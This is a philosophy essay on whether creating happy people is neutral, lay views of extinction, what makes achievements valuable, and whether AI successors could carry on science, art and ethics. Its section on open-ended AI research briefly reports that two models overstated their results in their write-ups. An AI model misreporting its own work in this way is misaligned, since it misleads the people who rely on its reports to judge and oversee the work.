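Mogensen shows that it is difficult to hold both that creating happy people makes the world neither better nor worse and that it would be good for science and art to continue. Many people hold both views, which seem to let them regret extinction without wanting there to be as many people as possible.

According to the principle of neutrality, adding people whose lives are worth living makes an outcome neither better nor worse. The philosopher John Broome pointed out that this cannot mean the outcomes with and without them are equally good. Suppose adding Ben with a welfare of 5 left things exactly as good as before, and so did adding him with a welfare of 6. The two additions would then be equally good, yet the second is better, because Ben is better off and nobody is worse off. Defenders of neutrality therefore say that the larger population is neither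 better nor worse than the smaller one, nor exactly as good.

Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy" because it can cancel out the value of other changes, whether good or bad. Mogensen notes that this partly helps the case for survival, since a few miserable lives among many good ones need not make continuing worse than extinction. But neutrality can also cancel out good things. Mogensen's examples involve only welfare, but a similar one includes a scientific discovery.

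| Outcome | Ana's welfare | Ben's welfare | Great discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 5 | never exists | no |
| Discovery | 5 | 1 | yes |
| Comfort | 5 | 5 | no |

Comfort only adds Ben's good life to Extinction, so by neutrality it is not better than Extinction. Suppose Comfort's four extra units of welfare outweigh the discovery, so that Comfort is better than Discovery. Then Discovery cannot be better than Extinction, because if it were, Comfort would be too. Yet Discovery differs from Extinction only by adding Ben's life, which is neutral, and the discovery, which is good. If Ben stands for billions of future people, and the discovery for all future science and art, those achievements may not be enough to make survival better than extinction.

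Broome avoids this conclusion by rejecting neutrality. Anyone who also rejects it and holds that good lives make the world better can say that extinction is bad because of the happiness it prevents, with the loss of ideal goods as an extra reason. Parfit's believers in ideal goods might prefer to deny that Ben's gain could outweigh the discovery, since they see little value in the mere sum of happiness. But they would have to deny this of every possible gain, however large, because the argument needs only one possible future in which people are happy enough to make up for the lost achievements. That brings them close to the 1986 view that Parfit himself called "crazy".

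### What the public thinks about the three outcomes

Parfit expected most people to disagree with him about which of his two differences was greater. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) tested a version of his question on the public. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the difference was greater between the first two outcomes or between the last two. The researchers counted those who chose the last two as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

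Some participants saw one of four other versions. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. A third added a reminder to consider the long-term consequences, and a fourth said that any surviving humanity would go on to a very long and very good future. The samples were 1,251 people in Britain, 855 in the United States, 196 Oxford students, and 71 people who called reducing existential risk their most important cause. The students and the existential-risk group saw only the plain version and the version with the very good future. The percentages below show how many of those who ranked the outcomes as expected found extinction uniquely bad.

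| Version | Britain | United States | Oxford students | Existential-risk group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Long-term reminder | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit was right about what most people think, at least when they have only the plain description. Even fewer people might have agreed with his own view if they had been given his original example. In that example, the first step kills 99 times as many people as the second, whereas with 80% dead it kills four times as many. Schubert and colleagues changed the figure to make recovery seem more plausible, which should also make it easier to agree with Parfit.

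They conclude that people focus on the victims and neglect the long-term future. The results mostly fit this, although the effect of the sterility version was not statistically significant in the United States. A single reminder that humanity could have a long future roughly doubled the share of people who agreed with Parfit, so many who disagree with him seem to share more of his values than their first answers suggest.

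The effect of describing a very good future is harder to interpret, because the utopian text changed several things at once. It said that humanity would recover from the 80% catastrophe, while the reminder had said only that it might. It also described a world without war, crime or depression, in which people are much happier. It mentioned science and art only indirectly, in a warning that with extinction "all of human knowledge and culture will be lost forever". So the participants who changed their minds may have been thinking of future happiness, the certainty of recovery, or the loss of existing culture. We cannot tell from the study how many of them were moved by achievements that would never happen.

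Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked people why extinction would be bad, but did not repeat the three-way comparison. Between 66% and 70% of participants in two American samples and one Chinese sample said that extinction within the next hundred years would be bad, and fewer than one in ten said it would be good. In one of the American samples (185 people), the most strongly endorsed reasons for thinking it bad included the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who would die. The second American sample (251 people) considered a painful extinction worse than a painless one but on average thought both were bad, whereas most equivalence theorists would not call a painless and voluntary extinction bad.

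These results don't show that Parfit's ranking is correct. People might neglect the future when they read the plain version, or they might be too easily impressed by a description of utopia. In both the British and the American samples, participants who did better on a test of careful reasoning were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad, but careful reasoners can make the same mistake. Nearly everyone in the existential-risk group agreed with Parfit, but this is also weak evidence, since some of them probably chose their cause because they already held his view. To learn more about ideal goods in particular, researchers could describe two futures with equally happy people, one full of discoveries and one with none, and ask participants whether extinction would be a greater loss in the first case.

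## What gives an achievement its value, and whether a machine's could have it

The force of Clifton's objection depends on whether the value of an achievement lies in the finished work or in someone's exercise of skill. This also affects whether AI systems could supply the ideal goods after human extinction. The value may lie in the product, such as a theorem or a symphony, in the mind that understands or enjoys the product, or in the exercise of the ability that produced it. An AI successor would have to meet different requirements in each case.

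Suppose that four finders independently produce the same proof of a famous conjecture, symbol for symbol. The first is a mathematician who worked on it for ten years. The second is a conscious AI system that took six hours and experienced seeing why the theorem is true. The third is an AI system that went through the same steps in the same time but has no subjective experience. The fourth is a program that prints random strings of symbols and passes each one to a proof checker. If the proof takes 10,000 symbols from an alphabet of 50, the chance that a random string of that length matches it is about one in 10¹⁶⁹⁹⁰, but assume that the program finds it anyway.

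### The proof itself

If the value lies entirely in the product, the four finders have done equally well. *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2007) uses the term "nonhumanistic perfectionism" for views on which great art and science have value beyond any effect on human lives. On the simplest such view, a successor could realize this value without having a mind, as long as it produced good theorems and symphonies.

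That is probably too simple. A program that printed every possible string of 10,000 symbols would print every proof of that length, mixed in with vastly more nonsense, and few people would say that it had completed mathematics. A proof checker could remove the nonsense, but nearly all the remaining proofs would be of statements nobody cares about, such as 417 + 3 = 420. Something would still have to pick out the theorems that matter. The fourth finder relied on whoever gave it the conjecture to do that, and after human extinction it would have nobody to rely on.

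The philosopher Gwen Bradford (2012), in *The Value of Achievements*, argues that the value of the product cannot account for the whole value of an achievement. Her clearest examples come from sport. Paula Radcliffe's record-breaking marathon and the first ascent of Everest were great achievements, but having crossed a finish line or being on top of a mountain has no value in itself. We can learn less from these examples about the ideal goods, because a theory of gravity or a just society does seem worth having, however people came by it. We admire the mathematician more than the random program, but it is a further and more doubtful claim that the world is better if she finds the proof than if the program does.

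### The mind that understands it

In *Perfectionism*, Hurka (2021) lists the goods that perfectionists have historically valued, including knowledge, moral virtue, aesthetic appreciation and the achievement of difficult goals. A person can have knowledge or appreciation without having made anything. If the value of science lies in knowledge, a reader gains as much from the random program's proof as from the mathematician's identical one, and neither proof has value until somebody understands it.

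While people are alive, AI systems without minds could add to the value of science by finding proofs for people to understand. After human extinction, the successors would have to understand the proofs themselves, and listen to the music themselves. The third finder may be able to explain the proof, spot a gap in a similar one and apply its method elsewhere, which is much of what a teacher looks for in a student. Whether these abilities amount to understanding depends partly on what consciousness contributes.

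It is also unclear how an achievement's value depends on the number of minds that understand it. It seems better for 300 specialists to understand the proof than for one. But if a successor understood it, its operators could make a million copies of that successor in an afternoon, and it is hard to believe this would make the discovery a million times as valuable. Believers in ideal goods presumably care more about what a civilization understands than about how many of its minds understand it. If so, a few excellent successors might supply nearly as much of this good as billions would.

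### Difficulty and competence

Bradford attributes much of an achievement's value to the process. In her book *Achievement* (2015), she defines an achievement as a difficult process that an agent carries out competently and that ends in a product. In *Featured Philosop-her*, Bradford (2016) gives the example of tying shoelaces, which is no achievement for most people but is one for a man with one arm, because it is difficult for him. Climbing to the summit of Everest is also an achievement, but flying there by helicopter hardly is. She calls something difficult when it requires intense effort, so difficulty is always relative to a particular agent or class of agents.

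Competence rules out mere luck. Pritchard's *Achievements, luck and value* contrasts an Olympic champion who beats a strong field with one who wins because none of her rivals can compete. Bradford requires that agents know what they are doing, which, according to a review of her book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, means having enough justified true beliefs about the activity. She rejects the view that competence is reliability, meaning that the same process would usually succeed, because some real achievements, such as the development of penicillin, were unlikely.

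A machine can be perfectly reliable without being at all competent. Given unlimited time, a program that tried every string in order of length would be certain to find the proof. But it would have no beliefs about mathematics, and its success would be no more of an achievement than the random program's.

Bradford argues that difficulty can make an achievement more valuable, even though people usually try to avoid it. She points out that people bake bread and brew beer at home when they could easily buy better, which suggests that they value doing difficult things for their own sake. Her explanation is perfectionist. She holds that it is good to exercise the capacities characteristic of human beings, and she includes both the will and reason among them. Effort exercises the will and competence exercises reason, and exercising them together is worth more than doing something that takes only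 willpower and then something that takes only thought. An achievement is worth still more if its product is valuable.

Bradford's two conditions separate the four finders as follows.

| Finder | Effort | Competence | Achievement for the finder? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematician | Ten years of it | Yes | Yes, a great one |
| Conscious AI | Perhaps none | Yes | Only if it made an effort |
| Non-conscious AI | Perhaps none | Only if it has beliefs | Only if it has beliefs and made an effort |
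| Random search | None | No | No |

Six hours is long enough for an intense effort, so the short time does not count against the conscious AI. The problem is that it is unclear what effort would be for such a system. It can hardly be computation or electricity, because then running the same system on wasteful chips would make its achievement greater. Effort may be something like persisting when one would rather stop. In that case, a system that never wants to stop never makes an effort, and its proof is not an achievement for it, however brilliant. The more capable successors became, the more of their work would be effortless. They might produce many masterpieces that were, at best, small achievements.

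### Effortless masterpieces

Some people also produce great work with little effort. Bradford imagines the violinist Jascha Heifetz easily giving a flawless performance of Paganini's caprices. She accepts that this is not an achievement for him, but says it is an achievement in a looser sense, because the caprices are difficult for talented violinists in general. Von Kriegstein (2019), in *On Being Difficult*, objects that none of those other violinists was playing, so if the performance was not an achievement for Heifetz, it was not an achievement for anyone.

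Heifetz practised for years, but the Notre Dame reviewer describes a poet who writes superb short poems in bursts of inspiration and hardly practises at all. If an achievement gets its value from an actual exercise of the will, the fact that other poets would have had to struggle to write these poems does not give this poet's achievement its value. An AI system's training may not be equivalent to Heifetz's practice either, because it is doubtful that the system makes any effort while engineers adjust it, and the engineers' effort does not count as the system's.

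Years of practice do not fully explain why some human achievements are greater than others either. Von Kriegstein supposes that a mediocre semi-professional footballer has worked as hard as Lionel Messi. Messi's goals are still greater achievements, partly because what he does on the pitch is more difficult. Von Kriegstein calls Bradford's account "oddly egalitarian" because it implies that equal effort makes achievements equally difficult.

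This egalitarianism is a serious problem for Parfit's believers in ideal goods, who think that the highest achievements would come in future centuries. If someone painting horses on a cave wall 30,000 years ago strained as hard as any physicist ever will, then the painting was, in terms of difficulty, as great an achievement as anything still to come. More time would bring more such achievements, but not higher ones. To hold that the highest achievements lie ahead, believers in ideal goods have to give weight to the product, to skill, or to some kind of difficulty that does not depend on the agent's own effort. By any of these standards, an AI successor could also do well without effort.

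Von Kriegstein proposes a second kind of difficulty besides effort, which is a low probability of success for some suitable class of agents. Carrying heavy boxes downstairs takes intense effort, but most people who try will succeed. Hitting two home runs in a softball game takes no more effort than just playing in the game, but most players who try will fail. On this measure, the conjecture was difficult whether or not the conscious AI strained, since nearly every mathematician who attempted it would have failed. The random program's success was the most difficult of all because it was the least likely. Von Kriegstein similarly considers winning a lottery difficult, but not an achievement, because nobody can do it competently.

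How difficult an achievement is depends on which agents we measure it against. If we measure against humans, AI successors would be doing something difficult whenever they did long division in a thousandth of a second. If we measure against the successors themselves, a proof that any of them could find in six hours is not difficult, and neither is most of what would amaze us. They would then achieve something difficult only by solving problems that most of them fail to solve.

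If a superintelligence finds our open problems easy, it can go on to ones it finds hard, which would be far beyond us. This may be the best answer to the worry that its masterpieces would be effortless. The worry would return only if it ran out of hard problems worth solving or didn't want to attempt them.

Kieval (2023), in *Artificial achievements*, argues that one machine has already met Bradford's conditions. He credits the AI program AlphaGo itself with the achievement of beating the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in 2016. But he suggests that a machine's achievements might be real and still have no value, because Bradford bases the value of achievements on distinctively human capacities. If he is right, showing that the conscious AI's proof has value as an achievement would require showing both that the AI found it competently and with difficulty and that its abilities are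 of a kind worth exercising.

### Excellence and human nature

Hurka's 1993 book, also called *Perfectionism*, ties excellence to human nature more explicitly. On his narrow perfectionism, people should develop the properties that are "essential to humans and conditioned on their being living things" (quoted by Mogensen). The first condition excludes features that a person could lack and still be human, such as an ear for music, and the second excludes features that we share with stones, such as taking up space. *Perfectionism and Dignity*, by Gilabert, summarizes what remains as certain physical capacities together with theoretical and practical rationality. The mathematician has developed her theoretical rationality to a very high degree.

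Read literally, the definition excludes both AI systems, because they are neither human nor alive. It also excludes minds that are closer to ours. Mogensen imagines a future with no human organisms but billions of minds running on computers, originally made by scanning human brains and still thinking much as we do. If our mathematician had become such a mind in her ninth year of work, the same thoughts would have led her to the same proof, but under the definition her last year would not have counted as human excellence, which is difficult to accept. A narrow perfectionist could stretch the word "human" to cover her, but the case suggests that the value of her reasoning never depended on her being alive.

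Alternatively, each kind of being may have a good of its own. Cats would do well by developing a cat's nature, and AI systems by developing an AI system's nature. But engineers decide what an AI system's nature is. They could build one whose only essential capacity is to sort ten numbers, and it would fulfil its nature perfectly in every run.

Mogensen raises a similar problem about evolution. In H. G. Wells's *The Time Machine*, the Eloi are people of the year 802,701 who are physically and intellectually feeble because their ancestors made life too easy. If evolution removed our higher faculties, our descendants would not be failing to realize their own nature, so a narrow perfectionist seems to have no reason to regret the loss. Mogensen finds this hard to believe, and it is also hard to believe that there would be no reason for regret if our successors were undemanding beings who were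 perfect by their own standards.

Suppose the mathematician has realized 60% of her potential and the number sorter 100% of its potential. If we compare percentages, the number sorter ranks higher. To avoid that, we would have to measure how much good reasoning each of them does on a single scale, but then we would no longer need to know what kind of being is doing the reasoning. Hurka explicitly sets aside the question of how to include other species, and Mogensen considers it unresolved how to combine the goods of different kinds into a judgement about a whole outcome. So narrow perfectionists currently have no way to work out whether a world of flourishing successors would be better or worse than a world of flourishing humans.

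A perfectionist can avoid the problem by leaving out human nature. Hurka notes that theories that are perfectionist only in a broad sense simply list the goods. His own later list, according to *The Best Things in Life* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, is pleasure, knowledge, achievement, virtue and friendship. If knowledge is good wherever it occurs, the conscious AI's knowledge of the theorem is as good as the mathematician's, and no conversion between species is necessary. Parfit's believers in ideal goods can take the same position.

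Human nature was supposed to explain why knowledge is on the list and, for example, the ability to hold one's breath is not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that anyone who gives up that explanation still has to say something about why some things count as goods and others do not. Giving it up still seems worthwhile, since the explanation gives such odd results about the Eloi and the scanned mathematician. Bradford could also give it up, by holding that will and reason are worth exercising in any being that has them. A machine's achievements would then have value if the machine really had a will.

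### Whether anyone has to be conscious

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom imagined a technologically advanced society whose structures are more intricate and intelligent than anything on Earth today, but which contains no being that is conscious or whose welfare matters. He compared it to "a Disneyland without children", since it would have economic miracles but nobody to benefit from them.

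Erler (2024), in *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, describes a similar world in terms closer to the ideal goods. He is commenting on a proposal by Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça to prepare AI successors as a kind of insurance against human extinction. He asks readers to imagine a world populated by systems like AlphaZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, and its equivalents in science, morality and culture. These systems keep advancing their fields, but no conscious observer ever notices. Erler doubts that such a world would have much value.

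He also considers our own lives. He grants, for the sake of argument, that a person could survive as a non-conscious AI system with the same beliefs, desires and memories, and that goods such as knowledge and excellence do not depend on experience. He still thinks few of us would want extra years in a state like sleepwalking, unaware of what we were doing, even if we became extraordinarily good at chess or finished a novel that no one would ever consciously read.

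The sleepwalking case is weaker evidence about ideal goods than the AlphaZero world is, because it concerns what we want for ourselves. Someone might see no benefit to herself in those extra years and still think it good for the novel to exist. In both cases, Erler removes both the conscious maker and the conscious audience. If our mathematician had instead died with the proof half finished, and the non-conscious AI had completed it for her colleagues to read, hardly anyone would call the proof worthless. Many people would be much less sure if all the readers had died too. So the missing audience seems to account for much of what is disturbing about Erler's world.

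The history of mathematics also suggests that the maker need not be conscious of every step. Henri Poincaré reported that a key idea about Fuchsian functions came to him as he was stepping onto an omnibus, when he had not been thinking about mathematics. Nobody values his discovery less because he did part of the work unconsciously. Still, he consciously recognized the idea when it came to him, which the third finder could never do.

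How much consciousness matters depends on where the value of an achievement lies. If it lies in the product alone, no successor needs to be conscious. If it lies in knowledge, it is less clear whether a successor must be conscious. A mathematician still knows her theorem in dreamless sleep, so knowing something does not require experience at the time, but she can wake up and think about it, and knowledge may depend on that ability. Appreciating music seems to require experience almost by definition. Effort requires experience if it has to feel like something, but not if it is only persistence in the face of obstacles.

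Philosophers also disagree about what a being needs in order to matter for its own sake. Mogensen reports that many think only beings capable of pleasant or unpleasant experiences matter in this way. Some, including David Chalmers, allow that consciousness might be enough without such feelings. On that view, a successor that consciously saw why the theorem was true could matter even if it felt neither pleasure nor boredom. Others, including Peter Carruthers and Shelly Kagan, think that preferences may be enough, even in a being with no conscious experience.

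If Carruthers and Kagan are right, things could go well or badly for the third finder. It might want the proof and be better off for getting it, so Bostrom's society might contain somebody who benefits after all. But this would not show that the proof has the value believers in ideal goods are looking for, because getting what one wants is a different good from understanding. The finder would be just as well off if it had wanted to count blades of grass and succeeded.

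One could also treat consciousness as a condition instead of a further good, so that knowledge and skill are valuable only when they belong to a conscious being. Strangely, this implies that if engineers gave the third finder a single faint sensation, such as a constant hum, its worthless proof would become a great achievement, although the hum had nothing to do with mathematics. To avoid this, one would probably have to require that the finder experience the proof itself, or at least be able to. That condition is much more demanding, and a conscious system could fail to meet it.

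### How much is known about AI consciousness

Nobody knows whether any AI system is conscious or could be, partly because scientists do not agree on a theory of consciousness in humans. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium, a collaboration that included supporters of rival theories, published an experiment in *Nature* that tested two leading theories, global neuronal workspace theory and integrated information theory, on 256 people. The results fit some predictions of both theories and conflicted with others. Global neuronal workspace theory implies that a computer might be conscious if it shared information between its parts in the right way, while integrated information theory implies that an ordinary digital computer would not be conscious in any significant way, whatever program it ran.

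The neuroscientist Anil Seth argued in *Conscious Artificial Intelligence and Biological Naturalism* (2025) that consciousness probably depends on being alive. If he is right, nobody could build the second finder on today's hardware. Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues were more open to the possibility in *Identifying Indicators of Consciousness in AI Systems* (2025). They proposed checking AI systems for indicators drawn from several scientific theories, such as a global workspace. Finding an indicator should make us more confident that a system is conscious, but would not prove it.

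Erler concludes that we would have much stronger reasons to create successors if we could assume that they would be conscious, so tests for consciousness are important. The quality of their work can't serve as a test, because the second and third finders produce the same proof in the same time. Both might also call its central step beautiful, because AI systems learn from the writing of human mathematicians, who describe proofs that way.

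This uncertainty would probably affect all successors of the same design together. If the chance that they are conscious is one in three, that probably means a one in three chance that nearly all of them would have experiences and a two in three chance that none would, not that a third of them would. Someone who thinks the ideal goods require conscious minds would then be accepting a two in three chance of losing those goods entirely, though the successors' theorems and symphonies could be exactly the same in either case.

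## Science, art and moral progress by AI

Even conscious successors would produce the ideal goods only if they were good at science, art and justice and had some reason to pursue them. There is now a fair amount of evidence about AI systems' ability, mostly from mathematics, but very little about what they would do unprompted.

### Two theorems in two weeks

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on a single line. If this conjecture, now called the Riemann hypothesis, is true, it limits how irregular the prime numbers can be. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and the standard estimate is too high by about 38,000. The hypothesis implies that the error there cannot exceed about 1.1 million, and it sets a similar limit however far one counts.

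Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis on November 20, 2026 that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes his account of their roles. Alpöge planned to combine two quite different ideas that he had seen at work in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to the right setting for the real problem. Then, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". His example involves Stepanov's older method for proving a counterpart of the hypothesis in which polynomials replace whole numbers. That method relies on multiplicity, roughly the number of times a function vanishes at a point, and it is hard to find anything similar for whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude imitated it with a chain of constructions called theta lifts. For a certain sum over the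 primes up to *X*, Claude suggested a chain √*X* steps long, which is a million steps for the primes below a trillion.

Alpöge published the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer accepts a theorem only if every step follows from earlier ones. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after confirming that the formal statement matches the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiles and proves exactly that statement, and that several independently written checkers accept the proof. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, by the mathematician Michael Rubinstein (2026), reports that his own checks on all 175,187 files found no errors.

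The invariant subspace problem is about linear operators, which are rules for transforming vectors. In a finite-dimensional complex space, every linear operator maps some line into itself, and mathematicians use this to break complicated operators into simpler pieces. For decades they had asked whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space also maps some closed subspace into itself, apart from zero and the whole space. On November 14, 2026, an internal research version of Claude found a counterexample, which it built as the limit of operators that come from finite-dimensional spaces of increasing dimension.

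People contributed less to this result. The Spanish blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras (2026) reports in *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* that Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the argument and worked with Claude on the writing. Claude had also read a construction from OpenAI's October result on a more modest problem. That construction kept its building blocks separate, whereas Claude coupled copies of the same block through small perturbations.

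Anthropic posted the five-page paper on December 2 with a Lean proof. No machine can check that a formal statement means what mathematicians intend, so a person has to read it. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) confirmed that the statement concerns Hilbert spaces and ran the proof through three separate checkers. Such care seems reasonable given the problem's history. Carl Cowen and Eva Gallardo announced the opposite answer in 2013 but withdrew their paper after a gap was found, and Per Enflo posted another argument for that answer in 2023.

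### Proofs that nobody understands

Mathematicians can read the invariant subspace proof, and one of them, Cătălin Badea, published a walkthrough of the construction within days. By contrast, Alpöge's attempt to write out the Riemann proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics*). One expert told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* column that the outline Alpöge posted "reads like it was written by an insane person". By November 22 Rubinstein had drafted a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems. It reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler statements but does not prove them.

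Mathematicians now know from this 250,000-page proof that the Riemann hypothesis is true, which most of them already believed, but they cannot yet say why. If the value of science lies in understanding, humanity has so far received only part of what the proof offers. It is not clear that Claude understands the argument as a whole either. If it did, one would expect a better written version.

Alpöge expects the argument to become much simpler, and a shortened proof followed on November 25. But people are doing much of this simplifying because they want to understand, and a civilization of successors might not bother. It could accumulate certified theorems for a million years without anyone knowing why they hold. If the value of science lies in knowledge, those theorems might be worth very little.

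### Who chooses the questions

People had chosen both questions. Riemann wrote that he had set aside the search for a proof after a few fleeting attempts, because he did not need one for his immediate purpose. His paper is nevertheless among the most admired in mathematics, mostly because he saw that the zeros of the zeta function determine how the primes are distributed. One could reasonably rank that insight above the proof that came 167 years later.

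The proof also depended on expert guidance. In a round-up of reactions, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes how Quanta contrasted Alpöge's months of work with Claude against the 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of them from a single prompt. The OpenAI results show that AI systems can solve many problems without expert guidance. Successors could work for a long time on the many open problems they would inherit from us, but eventually they would need questions of their own.

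AI systems have done much worse at research without a set problem. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent an AI training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models, which already knew of the human method, did better but did not fully solve the task.

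In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions that people had already studied but not yet published on. The agents did all the engineering, and the original researchers judged the resulting papers and rejected both. The test was part of a Princeton project called CRUX, and according to *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), the team recorded its predictions before the agents started. Two questions are too few to estimate a success rate, but the agents showed the same pattern Epoch found, competent engineering and poor judgement about what the results were worth.

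Part of the gap between these failures and the two theorems exists because both studies used older models. The rest may come from how easy the work is to check. A system that tries ten thousand approaches to a theorem can discard the bad ones automatically, because a checker rejects any flawed proof, but there is no comparable check for a dull question or a misleading experiment. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". If he is right, progress should be fastest in mathematics and engineering, and it is less clear what to expect in fields where the main difficulty is deciding what is worth doing.

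Claude has shown some signs of this kind of judgement. In an earlier attempt to prove the Riemann hypothesis, it failed but obtained a different result. According to Anthropic, it volunteered to write this result up as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist validate it. So it recognized that something nobody had asked for was worth keeping. The Decoder reports Anthropic's view that Claude can handle the incremental work between paradigm shifts, with people making only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction. That is a large change in how research happens, but deciding the direction of a project is different from deciding which project to pursue, and Anthropic's description doesn't include the paradigm shifts themselves.

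A test that Jack Clark describes in his newsletter Import AI comes closer to theory. An agent receives a sample of an unknown material and a simulator of how heat passes through it, and can design four experiments. The simulator may be physically wrong, for instance because it omits a glued joint in the real sample. When real physics was missing from the simulator, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were reliable at their default settings. Urbain Le Verrier did something similar in 1846, when he inferred that Uranus was straying from its predicted orbit because an unknown planet was pulling on it. He later tried to explain Mercury's orbit the same way and predicted a planet that does not exist. Explaining Mercury's orbit required Einstein to replace Newton's theory of gravity. The heat test does not require agents to replace the theory of heat.

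These results don't suggest that AI systems will never do what Einstein did, and it would be rash to assume they won't, given how fast the rest has changed. But expecting successors to reach the highest achievements in science still means extrapolating from AI's excellent answers to an ability to ask excellent questions. Yates (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis*, wants to put people back at the center of deciding which questions and answers matter. After human extinction, successors would have to make those decisions alone.

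### Art and blind tests

Art has no proof checker, so researchers usually ask people which of two works they prefer without saying who made them. In one of the more demanding tests, *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked writers from graduate writing programs and AI models to imitate the styles of 50 award-winning authors in passages of up to 450 words. Then 159 readers, some of them trained writers, compared the passages blind.

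When the models worked only from instructions and examples, the trained readers strongly preferred the human passages. After the researchers trained ChatGPT further on each author's complete works, the trained readers preferred the AI passages, clearly for faithfulness to the author's style and more modestly for quality of writing. The researchers attribute the change largely to the AI passages no longer having habits such as frequent clichés.

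This is impressive, but the test could hardly have detected a new high point in literature. Its standard was an existing author's style, so a passage in an entirely new style would have lost points. A 450-word passage also leaves out most of what makes a novel great, including anything that depends on what happened 300 pages earlier.

First impressions can also mislead. Brian Porter and Edouard Machery (2024) compared poems by ten well-known poets, from Chaucer to Dorothea Lasky, with ChatGPT's imitations of them. Non-expert readers could not tell them apart and on the whole rated the imitations higher. Porter and Machery suggest that these readers liked the AI poems because they were easier to understand, and mistook the difficulty of the human poems for incoherence. *Moby-Dick* sold only a few thousand copies in Melville's lifetime, and readers in 1851 would probably not have picked it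 out in a blind test either.

The most basic problem is that preference tests compare typical works, while Parfit's believers in ideal goods care most about the best ones. Suppose quality is normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for human works, and a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 for AI works. A random AI work would beat a random human work 81% of the time. Yet with a million works of each kind, the best human work would score about 4.9 and the best AI work about 3.4. AI systems would need more than 100 trillion attempts to match the best human work.

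These numbers are invented, and AI works may vary more than human ones, though there is some reason to suspect they vary less. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024) gave some writers story ideas from an AI model. Readers rated the resulting stories as better on average, but the stories were also more alike. This finding is weak evidence because it concerns similarity rather than quality, and the model was an older one. Nobody seems to have measured how good the very best AI works are, and doing so would be difficult until critics and other artists have known them for some decades.

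Success in short comparisons is also weak evidence of ability on larger projects. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, reports results from the Remote Labor Index, which tests whether AI systems can complete freelance projects from start to finish, including architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The best success rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026. At that rate of improvement, failure on ordinary commissions may soon stop being an argument against AI art. But satisfying a client is a much lower standard than the achievements valued by Parfit's believers in ideal goods.

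Influence on later work might be a better test of great art than preference. In a 2023 study of millions of moves, Minkyu Shin and colleagues found that professional Go players made better decisions and more previously unrecorded moves after AlphaGo's victories. If something made by an AI system changed how human painters or composers worked, that would be stronger evidence of its greatness than any number of votes.

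### Progress in ethics

Parfit thought that non-religious ethics might make the greatest progress, because so few people had worked on it. AI systems could add an enormous number of workers. How good they would be is less certain, and some of the evidence has the same weakness as the evidence about art. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) found that Americans rated advice from GPT-4o as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than advice from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Readers may well be right about which advice is more helpful, but they would probably give low ratings to a correct but unwelcome moral discovery, as most readers in 1700 would have done with advice to abolish slavery.

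Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder (2025) found that several models favored inaction over action more strongly than people did. Most of the models also leaned towards answering "no", so rewording a question to ask about the opposite choice could flip their advice. In *Discerning What Matters*, Daniel Kilov and colleagues (2025) found that models did better than ordinary people on standard ethical examples, which already single out the relevant facts. Several models did significantly worse than people when they had to find those facts among irrelevant details.

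Skill in mathematics may not carry over to moral reasoning. In *MoReBench* (2025), Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues scored models' reasoning about 1,000 moral scenarios against criteria written by experts, and found that a model's results on mathematics, coding and science tests did not predict its score. All three studies used models that are now old, and newer models may no longer make the same mistakes. A more lasting difficulty, which Julia Haas and colleagues (2026) discuss in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, is that a model can give good moral answers by imitating what people have written, without reasoning morally.

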